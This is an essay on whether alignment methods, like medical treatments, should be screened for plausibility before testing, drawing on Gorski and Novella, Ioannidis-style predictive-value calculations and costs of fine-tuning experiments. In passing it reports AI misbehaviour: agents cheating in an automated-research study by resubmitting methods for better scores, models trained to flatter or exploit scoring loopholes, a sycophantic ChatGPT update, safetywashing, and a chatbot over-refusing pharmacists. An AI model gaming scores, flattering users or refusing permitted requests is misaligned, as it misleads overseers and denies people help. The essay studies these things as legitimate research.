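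*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) and *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) both set out London's reasoning. Medical knowledge of causes is so patchy that doctors often make decisions they can't explain, and the results of rigorous tests are frequently more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. Doctors who choose a simpler system that is easier to understand but less accurate will miss more diseases and treat more healthy people. London therefore called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", unless they can be shown to have other benefits that make up for the errors.

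London was defending the use of systems that have already passed good tests. If he is right, there is even less reason to demand an explanation before testing.

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that accuracy doesn't guarantee better health, because doctors may ignore advice from a system they don't understand. In *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Genin and Grote note that most studies of these systems use past data outside a clinical setting and tend to measure surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the outcomes patients care about. These limitations undermine the comparison with lithium for now, but London could answer that the systems need better trials.

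*Black-box assisted medical decisions* also replies to London's argument, which it treats as the best objection to its own case against black-box systems. It argues that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which factors she has weighed, and can decide against the drug if her patient is much older than anyone in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can do the same with an opaque AI system by comparing her patient with the people in its training data.

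The best reply is that a test result may not hold elsewhere. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes a system that, during development, detected diabetic eye disease better than expert ophthalmologists. When a hospital in Thailand used it, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, adds that a drug's mechanism stays constant, while some AI systems keep changing as they receive new data. Even a system with a fixed algorithm may draw on new kinds of data.

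We can trust a trial of an unexplained drug partly because the unknown mechanism is in the human body, which works much the same way in different countries. A neural network's mechanism comes from its training data, and we can't know which changes will break the network unless we know which features of that data it relies on. Blackman and Veerapen object that developers can expose this problem by being open about the training data, and that an explainable system may also fail to transfer. They have a point, since the hospital in Thailand discovered the lighting problem without any theory of the network. But the hospital found the problem by using the system, and testers can only find failures under the conditions they think to try.

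This problem is worse for alignment researchers, who usually test a method on one model and then want to use it on the next, which has different weights and training data and often greater abilities. Aspirin's success is therefore weak support for relying on an unexplained alignment method in a new model. It is still a good reason to let people test such a method, and doubts about whether the method will transfer are a reason to run more tests.

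### What could rule out an alignment method

Researchers often don't know how an alignment method works. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model has inference opacity if experts can't say why it gives a particular output for a given input, which is mainly what London's critics worry about. It has training opacity if experts can't say how its weights came from its training data. Training opacity is common because small changes to the data, or even to their order, can alter the result. Researchers may still be able to predict roughly what a method will do, much as an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

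If ignorance of the mechanism is normal, it can't be a reason to call a method impossible. One reason might be that no causal path leads from the method to the model's behaviour.

The probability that a model gives an answer *y* depends only on its weights θ, its input *x* and the surrounding software *s*, so we can write it as P(*y* | θ, *x*, *s*). The input includes any standing instructions and the conversation so far. The software includes filters, tools and the settings for choosing each fragment of text. Training data affect the probability only if they change θ, or if somebody puts them into *x* or makes them available through *s*. A method that changes none of θ, *x* and *s* therefore can't change the probability of any answer.

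Some methods can't work because they have no way to affect the behaviour they are meant to change. A priest's blessing of the data centre can't make a model more honest if he doesn't touch the equipment. Neither can writing a code of conduct that is never used to train or instruct the model. Fine-tuning a model today can't improve the answers it gave last week.

These exclusions meet Turner's versions of Howick's conditions better than most claims in medicine do. Engineers designed the arithmetic and can inspect every number in it, so the relevant knowledge is nearly complete. The network's complexity can't create an exception, because the conclusion holds for any weights. The remaining danger is that somebody overlooks a path. For example, if the company publishes its code of conduct on the web, a later model may be trained on it, which could affect that model's behaviour.

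Most odd-sounding proposals have an obvious path. Suppose somebody suggests thanking the model at the start of every conversation. This changes *x*, and a different input can produce a different output. Suppose somebody else wants to make a model more honest by fine-tuning it on poems about honesty. One small training step on a poem *d* moves the weights by η∇log *p*(*d*), where η is the step size. To a first approximation, the log-probability of answer *y* to an unrelated question *x* then changes by

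η ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*) · ∇log *p*(*d*).

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The sum is zero only if these products cancel out or if no weight affects both the poem and the answer. Neither is likely in a model that uses many of the same weights for nearly everything, so the poems will almost certainly change how the model answers questions about tax or chemistry, if only slightly. We can't predict from the formula whether the change will make the model more honest, make it less honest or only affect its style.

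The definition of an alignment method almost guarantees a causal path. A sceptic could fairly complain that this makes the test too easy to pass, because a homeopathic pill also has a causal path. The patient swallows it and the sugar reaches her stomach. The critics rule out only a particular effect of a particular component.

Developers can also apply the causal-path test to a method's individual components. Suppose they label a thousand training examples "sincere" in a spreadsheet column that the training program never reads and nobody uses to choose or order the examples. The model may become more honest after training on those examples, but the labels can't be the reason. That is no reason to forbid the experiment, since the examples themselves might work.

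When a reviewer calls an odd alignment proposal implausible, she usually means that she can't see why it would work. She may be right to expect little from poems about honesty, but she is more like a doctor in 1846 who had never heard of ether than a chemist who has calculated how many molecules remain in a 30C homeopathic remedy.

### Proofs that a training signal is not enough

Someone might object that theory can exclude more than this. Sometimes we can prove that the training signal (the information training uses to adjust the weights) can't distinguish the behaviour developers want from behaviour they don't want.

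Suppose developers train a chatbot to refuse requests for forged prescriptions, and every training example that mentions a prescription is a request for a forgery. Model A refuses only forgeries, while model B also refuses requests from honest pharmacists. If both models assign the same probabilities to all the answers in the training data, their losses are equal, L(θ_A) = L(θ_B), and the data provides no basis for choosing between them.

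Two companies might want incompatible behaviours, A and B, from the same model. If both train it on the same examples with the same procedure, including the same random choices, they will get the same weights, and at least one company won't get the behaviour it wants. Therefore, no procedure that receives only these examples can guarantee that developers get the behaviour they want.

This limit rules out a guarantee, but the good outcome is still possible. Fine-tuning starts with a model that has already processed a lot of text about pharmacists and forgers, and it changes the weights in small steps. Many sets of weights fit the examples equally well, but fine-tuning is much more likely to reach some than others. It may well reach A. Developers can seldom work out from theory which set it will reach, but they could get a good idea by testing the model on a few hundred questions from honest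 pharmacists.

The proof also helps the people running the experiment. Once they know their examples can't separate A from B, they can add some pharmacists' questions with helpful answers to the training data, and then A will have a lower loss than B. A reviewer who rejected the whole project because of the proof would miss this easy repair.

A stronger case is one in which a forger and a pharmacist send the chatbot exactly the same words, and it has no other information about either of them. Then θ, *x* and *s* are the same for both, and so are the probabilities of every answer. Fine-tuning can make the model more or less helpful to both, but it can't make the model more likely to help the pharmacist than the forger. If a researcher proposed to do this by fine-tuning alone, a reviewer could reject the proposal without testing it. She would have to reconsider if the developers let the model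 see whether a user holds a pharmacist's licence, because the two inputs would then differ.

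## Why medicine screens for plausibility, and which reasons carry over to AI

Reviewers can seldom show that an alignment method is impossible, so a rule against testing impossible methods would stop very few experiments. Gorski and Novella sometimes describe their rule as if it were that narrow. In a passage from their 2014 editorial that Gorski quotes on Science-Based Medicine, they write that a treatment can be biologically plausible even if nobody knows exactly how it works. They would exclude a treatment from testing only if its mechanism were so implausible that scientists could reasonably consider it impossible.

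Two of the trials they condemn tested treatments that no law of physics rules out. They object to these trials because of the danger, the expense and the lack of preclinical evidence. These objections might also apply to an alignment experiment that is merely unlikely to succeed.

### The case against "testing whether magic works"

The editorial's most serious complaint is that these trials can hurt people. One trial tested a regimen for pancreatic cancer that included an extreme diet, juices, large quantities of supplements and coffee enemas. The researchers gave up on random assignment and let patients choose between the regimen and chemotherapy. One-year survival was nearly four times as high with chemotherapy. The patients who chose the regimen may have differed from the others, but they also did worse than expected from the records of earlier patients.

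Gorski and Novella's other main example is the Trial to Assess Chelation Therapy (TACT), which cost US$30 million and took about a decade. Chelation removes metals from the blood, including minerals the body needs, and some alternative practitioners offer it for heart disease. In *Researching Magic* (2014), his summary of the editorial, Novella points out that trials also use researchers' time, a limited supply of patients, and space in journals and at conferences. The less plausible a treatment is, the less likely researchers are to get a working treatment from testing it.

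Novella also argues that implausible hypotheses produce more false positives, which are expensive because they prompt larger studies. It may take 10 to 20 years to find out whether a treatment works. TACT illustrates this better than the editorial suggests. Gorski and Novella describe its results as negative except among diabetics, but the main comparison, published in 2013, narrowly favoured chelation. The investigators then ran a second trial in diabetic patients and reported in 2024 that they had found no benefit.

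Meanwhile, the trial makes the treatment seem legitimate, which is Novella's complaint. He thinks a useless therapy could keep that legitimacy for 20 years.

Gorski asks whether a treatment needs a 50%, 10% or 1% chance of a positive result to justify a trial, and answers that it depends on the disease, the treatment and the expense of the trial. By that reasoning, a cheap and harmless test could be worth running even on a very unlikely idea.

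### Vohra and Boon's reply

Sunita Vohra, a paediatrician at the University of Alberta, and Heather Boon, a pharmacist at the University of Toronto, published a reply to the editorial in a journal of alternative medicine. Both had taken part in homeopathy research. They argued that Gorski and Novella assume we already understand how the body works, whereas science often starts from an observation that nobody can explain. They also pointed out that most plausible drugs fail, and that doctors need to know which complementary therapies help and which do harm because many patients use them anyway. They concluded that basic science should never be a reason to deny a therapy a clinical evaluation.

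Vohra and Boon are right that most plausible drugs fail. Only 14% of drugs that enter phase 1 trials eventually win approval, according to Earl, Dawson and Rid (2024), in *The Social Value Misconception in Clinical Research*. But Novella (2015), in *Basic Science Should Inform Clinical Science*, replies that the failure of plausible treatments doesn't make implausible ones likely to work. Antioxidants disappointed doctors whose theory of how they would work was incomplete, which gives us no reason to expect success from a treatment that contradicts basic physics. If 14% of plausible drugs work and almost no implausible ones do, plausibility is still a useful guide. To show otherwise, Vohra and Boon would have needed examples of treatments that worked after well-established science had ruled them out.

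Gorski and Novella both complain that Vohra and Boon attacked a position they don't hold. Novella describes plausibility as a continuum that includes treatments with no plausible mechanism but no particular reason to rule them out. He even accepts that a highly implausible treatment could work, though the clinical evidence would have to be strong enough to outweigh the basic science. This is a sensible standard for accepting a treatment, but it is hard to reconcile with a ban on testing such treatments, since nobody could collect that evidence without a trial.

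Gorski's partial answer is that when doctors notice a convincing effect they can't explain, they should try to find out why it happens in the laboratory. His ethical objection is to experiments on patients. That distinction matters a lot for AI because researchers usually try a new alignment method on a copy of a model that no member of the public uses, which is closer to an experiment on cells in a dish than to a clinical trial.

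### Why research on people must have social value

Many research ethicists would support Gorski and Novella on the more general ground that a study on people must have social value, a version of Emanuel and colleagues' first condition. The bioethicists David Wendler and Annette Rid defended this requirement in 2017, and *Social Value*, by van Delden and van der Graaf, lists Wendler and Rid's eight reasons. On their account, the requirement protects participants who can't consent, makes high-risk research on competent adults acceptable, preserves researchers' integrity, and prevents deception and exploitation. It also reflects good stewardship of public resources, promotes public trust, and maintains support for clinical research.

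Wendler and Rid require a study to have enough social value, and how much is enough depends on the risk. An ethics committee should reject a study that exposes people to significant risks and has no social value, even if the participants agree to it. Limited value may be enough when the risks are minimal.

In *The Social Value Requirement Reconsidered* (2014), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues that concern for public funds has little relevance to commercial research, and that a worthless study need not exploit people who benefit from taking part. Van Delden and van der Graaf reply that private funding doesn't justify burdening participants with a useless study, and that even a riskless study uses time, money and energy. The social value requirement is also hard to make precise. *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research* recounts that the drafters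 of a revision of the Declaration of Helsinki included social value in a public draft, then deleted it after complaints that it was vague.

About half of Wendler and Rid's reasons concern the people in the study, so they don't apply when the only subject is a research model. The reasons based on integrity, stewardship, trust and support for research still matter. But if the amount of value a study must have depends on its risks, very little value is enough to justify an experiment that endangers nobody.

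### A patient and a research model

Researchers can fine-tune a copy of a model's weights and delete the copy if the result is bad, leaving the original unchanged. But a patient who spends a year on coffee enemas instead of chemotherapy can't go back and start the chemotherapy a year earlier.

Alignment researchers can also create the condition they want to treat. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models to misbehave, for example by flattering users or exploiting loopholes in how a program scored their answers. Doctors can seldom do this. Some scientists proposed infecting healthy volunteers with COVID-19 to speed up vaccine development, but Earl and colleagues report that experts expected a suitable procedure to take at least 6 to 12 months to develop. By the time researchers had one, large ordinary trials had shown that several vaccines worked.

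Some laboratory experiments on AI could be dangerous. A capable model that researchers have trained to deceive might do damage if somebody stole it or gave it access to the internet. Some philosophers also think AI systems may come to have welfare. But these concerns depend on what the model can do, what it can access and whether it could have welfare, and they apply equally to well-understood methods. Fine-tuning a small, isolated model on poems about honesty is safe even if it is unlikely to work.

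### What a test costs

The graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models are expensive to buy but fairly cheap to rent. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a controlled comparison of ways to fine-tune models to recognise unsafe prompts, reports that all its experiments, including the pilots and follow-ups on rented machines, took 109 GPU-hours and cost $88.60. The study did not test an alignment method, but it involved the same kind of work.

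Other studies are larger. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) required about 1,000 GPU-hours, and *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) required about 2,050. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the second would have cost about $4,100.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a more ambitious experiment, in which nine AI agents worked on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents proposed methods, tested them and learned from the results. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the search took 800 agent-hours over five days and cost about $18,000. TACT's budget was more than 1,600 times as large.

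The difference in time is just as large. Researchers testing a heart treatment have to wait for patients to have heart attacks, and approved drugs spend an average of nearly a decade in human research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that each fine-tuning run in the April experiment took less than two hours.

These figures are for small models, however. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* used models with at most 8 billion weights and notes that larger ones require industrial-scale resources. Some proposals also can't be tested on an existing model. For example, testing the effect of removing certain texts from the original training data requires training a model from scratch, which costs many millions of dollars for the most capable models. Gorski and Novella's argument about money applies to such experiments.

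Researchers can try the idea on a small model first, but that test may not show whether it works on a production model. The agents in the April experiment closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, performance improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, and they tried only one idea. Still, anyone who relied on the small-model result would have been too optimistic.

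### Scarce researchers

Wen and colleagues write that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers", and that they have many more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Researchers who spend time on a hopeless idea could therefore have spent it on a better one. This is Novella's argument about researchers' time, and it applies to AI without much change.

Researchers' time can cost far more than computing, as a later experiment shows. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked 28 experienced safety researchers for methods to correct misbehaviour such as deception. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and earned $150 an hour, so each idea could cost up to $1,200. Each method then received about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, which costs a few dollars.

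A plausibility screen uses researchers' time. If two experts, at $150 each, spend an hour discussing whether a method could work, the discussion costs far more than the training run would. The screen saves money only if it is quick or stops an idea before somebody has spent a day developing it.

AI agents are also making it cheaper to produce ideas. Chen and colleagues used agents that cost roughly $4 an hour and tried between 44 and 221 methods for each of ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs after seeing results. Anthropic expects that the bottleneck could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. Designing a good evaluation takes skilled people, but they can then reuse it easily for each new method. A strange proposal therefore adds little work unless it scores well and somebody has to find out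 why.

### Repeating the test

A false positive should also do less harm in a laboratory, because researchers can repeat the experiment. They can give two identical copies of a model different training and compare them, which a doctor can't do with a patient. They can repeat the comparison with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports five training runs for each version of its models with 7 to 20 billion weights, but only one for those with 70 billion, because of the cost. This advantage therefore shrinks as models grow.

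Easy repetition also creates false positives. If researchers test 200 methods and report the one with the highest score, luck has probably contributed to that score. Some of the agents in Chen and colleagues' study resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better result. This was one of the main kinds of cheating, and the researchers detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs.

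Chen and colleagues guarded against lucky results by keeping one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour secret from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark in all ten cases. Because the researchers used those scores to choose which methods to examine further, they then ran a separate automated audit that had played no part in the selection. None of these checks required judging beforehand whether a method was plausible.

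### Respectable tests and safetywashing

Companies can also use a test to make a product look respectable. Earl and colleagues describe ADVANTAGE, a trial in which the drug company Merck compared its painkiller rofecoxib with an older drug, supposedly to study side effects in the stomach and gut. Marketing executives had designed it mainly to get doctors to start prescribing rofecoxib. Merck's head of research called the trial "intellectually redundant", since the company started a more rigorous one on the same side effects shortly after ADVANTAGE began. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

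Rofecoxib had a well-understood mechanism and relieved pain, so the plausibility rule would have allowed ADVANTAGE. An AI company could similarly test a plausible alignment method on a few easy questions, publish the improvement and tell the public that its model is safe. The public could not easily tell how weak the test was.

Critics call a related practice safetywashing, which means presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. Richard Ren and colleagues studied it in *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper that asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They collected the scores of dozens of models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined them into one capability score for each model:

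cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is model *i*'s standardised score on test *j*. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, sets the weights wⱼ so that the combined score c captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The researchers then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order as c.

Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. More capable models scored better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on a benchmark of moral judgement. A company could therefore improve its scores on these benchmarks just by building a more capable model. Other benchmarks did not follow this pattern, and more capable models appeared less safe on a test of dangerous knowledge.

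A safety improvement can be real even if it correlates with capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false medical answers, its users are safer. But the company would have built that model anyway, and its score is little evidence about problems that capability doesn't solve, such as a willingness to lie. In 2025 Ren and colleagues released MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

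Chen and colleagues avoid the simplest kind of safetywashing by comparing the same model before and after a short period of training, and they reject any method that damages general ability. Their results could still reassure people too much. In a follow-up, a weaker Claude model spent 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and its best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version closed 72%. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive further training.

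### Trying a method on the public

Gorski and Novella's concern about participants applies most directly when a company tries a method on a model that people are already using. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. One of the changes was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

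OpenAI later explained that the results of its standard evaluations and of a trial on a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases tested specifically for flattery.

A plausibility screen would probably not have stopped the ChatGPT update, because there was an obvious reason to think training on users' approval would produce answers they liked. Medicine's protections for trial participants are more relevant. Patients in a trial know they are in one, can refuse, and usually have an independent committee that can stop the trial if the treatment is hurting them. ChatGPT's users had none of these protections, and would have needed them just as much if OpenAI had understood exactly how its new training worked.

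## How accurate a plausibility screen is, and when it pays

A plausibility screen selects proposals for testing by judging how likely each one is to work. An ethics committee uses one when it turns down a trial of reiki, and so does a research manager who refuses computer time for fine-tuning a model on poems about honesty. Either may admit a method that doesn't work, which wastes a test and may produce a positive result by luck. They may also reject a method that does work, in which case they will probably never discover the mistake.

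A medical test can make the same two errors, so we can judge a plausibility screen in the same way. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) judge laboratory research on cancer this way, likening it to a "diagnostic machine" that picks out ideas worth trying on patients.

The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate *b* is the share of proposals that really work. The sensitivity *s* is the share of working proposals that the screen admits, and the specificity *c* is the share of non-working proposals that it rejects. Out of all proposals, a fraction *bs* work and get through, while a fraction (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) get through without working. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of admitted proposals that work, is therefore

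PPV = *bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)]

The same formula applies to an experiment, where *s* is the experiment's power (its chance of detecting a method that works) and 1 − *c* is the chance that a useless method tests positive, which researchers usually set at 5%.

### Why unlikely ideas produce so many false positives

Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. If half of the methods work, they get 400 true positives and 25 false ones, so a positive result is right about 94% of the time. If only 1% of the methods work, the same experiments produce 8 true positives and about 50 false ones, so a positive result is right only about 14% of the time.

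Equivalently, a positive result multiplies the odds that a method works by *s*/(1 − *c*), which here is 80/5, or 16, as in the example of Leibovici's retroactive prayer.

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis made this argument famous in his 2005 essay *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which also accounts for bias. Let *u* be the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive, perhaps by trying several analyses and publishing the best one. If *u* is 10%, a working method's chance of a positive result rises only from 80% to 82%, but a useless method's chance rises from 5% to 14.5%. At a base rate of 10%, the PPV falls from 64% to 39%.

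Pandolfi and Carreras (2018), in *Why Current Statistics of Complementary Alternative Medicine Clinical Trials is Invalid*, use this reasoning against trials of alternative medicine. They start from odds of nine to one against a treatment working, a 10% base rate. They calculate that if a trial then gives a P value of exactly 0.05, there is still a 57% chance that the treatment does nothing. The formula above gives only 36% because it averages over every result below the threshold, and those results are, on average, stronger evidence than one that only just reaches it.

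They conclude that such trials are hard to defend ethically, but their own method doesn't support this. Even at odds of nine to one against the treatment, a P value of 0.001 lowers the chance that it does nothing to about 4%. A low base rate is a good reason to demand a stronger result, but it justifies skipping the trial only if nobody could get a strong enough result at an acceptable cost. That may be the case for homeopathy, but it isn't at odds of nine to one.

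The base rate is also usually a guess. Ridgeon, Bellomo and colleagues (2017), in *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials*, surveyed readers of a critical care newsletter about ten large trials that were still running. They asked how likely each treatment was to reduce deaths by at least as much as its investigators had assumed. The median estimate was 15%, but for most of the trials individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Depending on whose answer we use in the formula, a positive result would be almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. Only 166 of more than 6,000 subscribers replied, and some may have answered carelessly, but a committee of three or four reviewers could easily include people who disagree this much.

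Rough judgements of plausibility can still be useful once a result is in. *The need to reform our assessment of evidence from clinical trials* (Bagshaw and Bellomo, 2008) describes a British trial in acute myeloid leukaemia that compared five courses of chemotherapy with four. At the first interim analysis, the odds of death were 53% lower with five courses (P = 0.003). The data monitoring committee thought this benefit was too large to be clinically possible and recommended that the trial continue. By the end, there was no difference between the groups. If the trial had stopped early and doctors had believed the result, later patients would have had an extra course of chemotherapy with no benefit.

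The committee made the right decision, but Bagshaw and Bellomo chose this example to show that plausibility matters. To know how reliable such judgements are, we would also need to count the committees that doubted a large benefit that turned out to be real. The leukaemia committee's doubts also led it to collect more data, which is the opposite of what the plausibility rule recommends.

### What a screen saves and what it loses

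Suppose researchers have 1,000 proposals, of which 100 work. Kane and Kimmelman's favourable estimate for laboratory research on cancer is a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 88%. A screen that accurate would admit 92 of the working methods and 108 of the 900 others. Of the 200 admitted, 46% would work, compared with 10% of the original proposals. The researchers would run 800 fewer tests but miss 8 working methods.

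They could also toss a coin for each proposal. This would save 500 tests but lose 50 working methods, and the share of working methods among those admitted would still be 10%.

Let *C* be the cost of a test and *V* the value of finding a working method. For now, assume that tests detect every method that works and that false positives do no harm. The laboratory screen saves 800*C* and loses 8*V*, so it is worthwhile only if *V* is less than 100*C*. The coin toss saves 500*C* and loses 50*V*, so it is better than testing everything only if *V* is less than 10*C*. But in that case an average proposal isn't worth testing, and the researchers would do better to test nothing than to toss a coin.

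In general, if a fraction *r* of the rejected proposals would have worked, rejecting them is worthwhile only if *rV* is less than *C*. For the laboratory screen *r* is 1% (8 out of 800), and for the coin toss it is 10%. A screen can therefore be a mistake even when many of the proposals it admits work, if too many of those it rejects would also have worked.

Nobody has measured *r*, even for cancer research. Kane and Kimmelman's numbers come from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which planned to repeat experiments from 50 influential papers and completed 17 replication studies. Five reproduced important parts of the original and six had mixed results. Kane and Kimmelman count half of the mixed results as successes, which gives 8 out of 17, or a PPV of 47%. If they count every unfinished replication as a failure, the PPV falls to 8 out of 50, or 16%. But the project repeated only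 papers with positive findings, so it provides no data on good ideas that laboratories had wrongly dropped. Kane and Kimmelman assume that 10% of ideas work and that 99% of the rejected ones don't.

Under the same assumptions, the lower PPV gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 44%. The table applies both estimates to the 1,000 proposals.

| Screen | Proposals admitted | Working methods admitted | Working methods lost | Pays if a working method is worth less than |
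|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research, favourable estimate | 200 | 92 | 8 | 100 tests |
| Laboratory research, unfavourable estimate | 600 | 96 | 4 | 100 tests |
| Coin toss | 500 | 50 | 50 | 10 tests |

The limit is 100 tests for both laboratory estimates because Kane and Kimmelman assume the same *r* for both, but the less accurate screen saves half as many tests.

A small fine-tuning experiment can cost from a few dollars to a few thousand. If a test costs $1,000, including the researcher's time, the laboratory screen pays only if a working method is worth less than $100,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users would presumably pay more than that for a reliable way to stop its model from deceiving them. But *V* is the value of a typical working method, which may be much lower because many methods improve a model only slightly or fix a problem that another method already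 fixes. If the test requires training a large model from scratch for $10 million, the screen pays if a working method is worth less than $1 billion.

Kane and Kimmelman also point out that later trials can catch false positives but can do little about false negatives, because researchers have less reason to repeat a negative experiment than a positive one. Kane and Kimmelman think this matters most in neglected fields, such as childhood cancers, because in a crowded field a rival laboratory may pick up an idea that somebody else rejected. An alignment method that any student can try on a small open model will probably be tested several times. A method that needs access to a frontier company's training system might be tested only once.

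### Adding the harm of false positives

Gorski and Novella's complaint was about more than the cost of tests, since they also worried about what happens after a useless treatment tests positive. Let *H* be the harm from one false positive, and suppose that 5% of useless methods test positive. The laboratory screen keeps out 792 useless methods, about 40 of which would have tested positive. It now saves 800*C* + 40*H* and still loses 8*V*, so it pays if

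*V* < 100*C* + 5*H*

For the coin toss, the condition is *V* < 10*C* + 0.45*H*.

If a false positive only leads to a few more tests of the method, *H* is small. At *H* = 5*C*, the limit for the laboratory screen rises from 100 tests to 125. But a company might rely on the false positive, release a model that still deceives people and stop looking for a better method. The harm could then be as large as the benefit of a method that works. If *H* equals *V*, the laboratory screen is worth using however small *C* is, because 5*H* alone is more than *V*. The possibility of such harm is the best argument for a screen.

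However, it assumes that people act on a single positive test. Suppose they instead repeat every positive test and act only if the second is positive too. If the two tests are independent, about 2 of the 900 useless methods pass both, compared with 45 that pass the first, and the repeats add 145 tests to the original 1,000. Because repeating the test already removes most false positives, the screen prevents far fewer, and the condition becomes roughly *V* < 106*C* + *H*/4. If *H* equals *V*, the screen is worth using only when a working method is worth less than about 141 tests.

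Repeating a test removes only errors due to chance. If an evaluation of the prescription chatbot doesn't include honest pharmacists, a method that makes the chatbot refuse them too will pass every time. A plausibility screen would help with this kind of error only if reviewers could foresee it, and then they could correct the test instead.

### How well medical experts predict results

The laboratory screen in these calculations consists of experiments on cells and mice. A committee that judges plausibility has only what its members know and can work out by discussion, so it would probably be less accurate.

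For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of newly registered trials how likely their trial was to succeed on its main outcome. About one in six replied, 740 in all, but only 104 of their trials had reported a main result by the time of the analysis. The investigators gave their trials a 60% chance of success on average, and 43% succeeded.

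To score the forecasts, the researchers used the Brier score:

(1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of success that an investigator gave trial *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the trial succeeded and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The investigators also scored 0.25, so their forecasts were no more accurate overall than saying 50% every time.

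The investigators were better at ranking trials than at estimating probabilities. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the successful trial had the higher forecast about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A funder could use that information. The investigators were judging trials they had already decided to run, so an independent reviewer might be less optimistic.

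To test whether this much skill is enough for a screen, suppose reviewers' ratings of working and non-working methods follow two bell curves of equal width, with an overlap that gives the same 76%. If reviewers set the bar low enough to admit 92% of the working methods, they would reject only about 34% of the non-working ones. With the 1,000 proposals in the example, they would save 316 tests and lose 8 working methods. Before counting the harm of false positives, the screen would be worthwhile only if a working method was worth less than about 40 tests.

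Cancer researchers have made worse forecasts. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees about mouse experiments that the reproducibility project was repeating. On average, the experts gave each experiment a 75% chance of producing a statistically significant result again. None of the five experiments with reported results did. Experts with more influential publication records were more accurate, but experts were less accurate on studies close to their own speciality. An ethics committee that sends each proposal to the nearest specialist may therefore get less accurate forecasts.

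Still, all five results came out the same way, so they can't show whether forecasters can tell a good experiment from a bad one. A pessimist who expected everything to fail would have got a perfect score without knowing any biology. Some replications may also have failed because the experiments were hard to repeat, not because the original findings were wrong. Kane and Kimmelman cite more encouraging studies, in which experts in psychology and the social sciences could collectively pick out the findings that would replicate.

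### How well AI researchers predict results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to get a chatbot to break its rules. The papers had already compared each pair on several benchmarks, and the task was to predict which idea had done better on most of them.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, one of which was alignment. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. Majority votes of five were right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. Counting only the best forecaster on each topic, chosen in hindsight, raised accuracy to 60%. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. It was right 64.4% of the time.

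The sample of 45 pairs is small. If the majority votes had a 60% chance of being right, they would still do this badly about 9% of the time, and the model beat them by only seven pairs. But the model was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, so the evidence that a trained model can predict results doesn't depend on the small comparison. Models without the special training did no better than chance.

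This study is weak evidence about how well reviewers can spot absurd ideas. All of the pairs came from published papers, so somebody had already thought each idea was worth implementing, and Wen and colleagues describe the 45-pair subset as challenging. The task was also to pick which of two ideas did better, and both might have worked. The results suggest that a reviewer would struggle to choose between two sensible ways of training a model to be honest, but they don't show whether she could pick out the one proposal in fifty that is nonsense.

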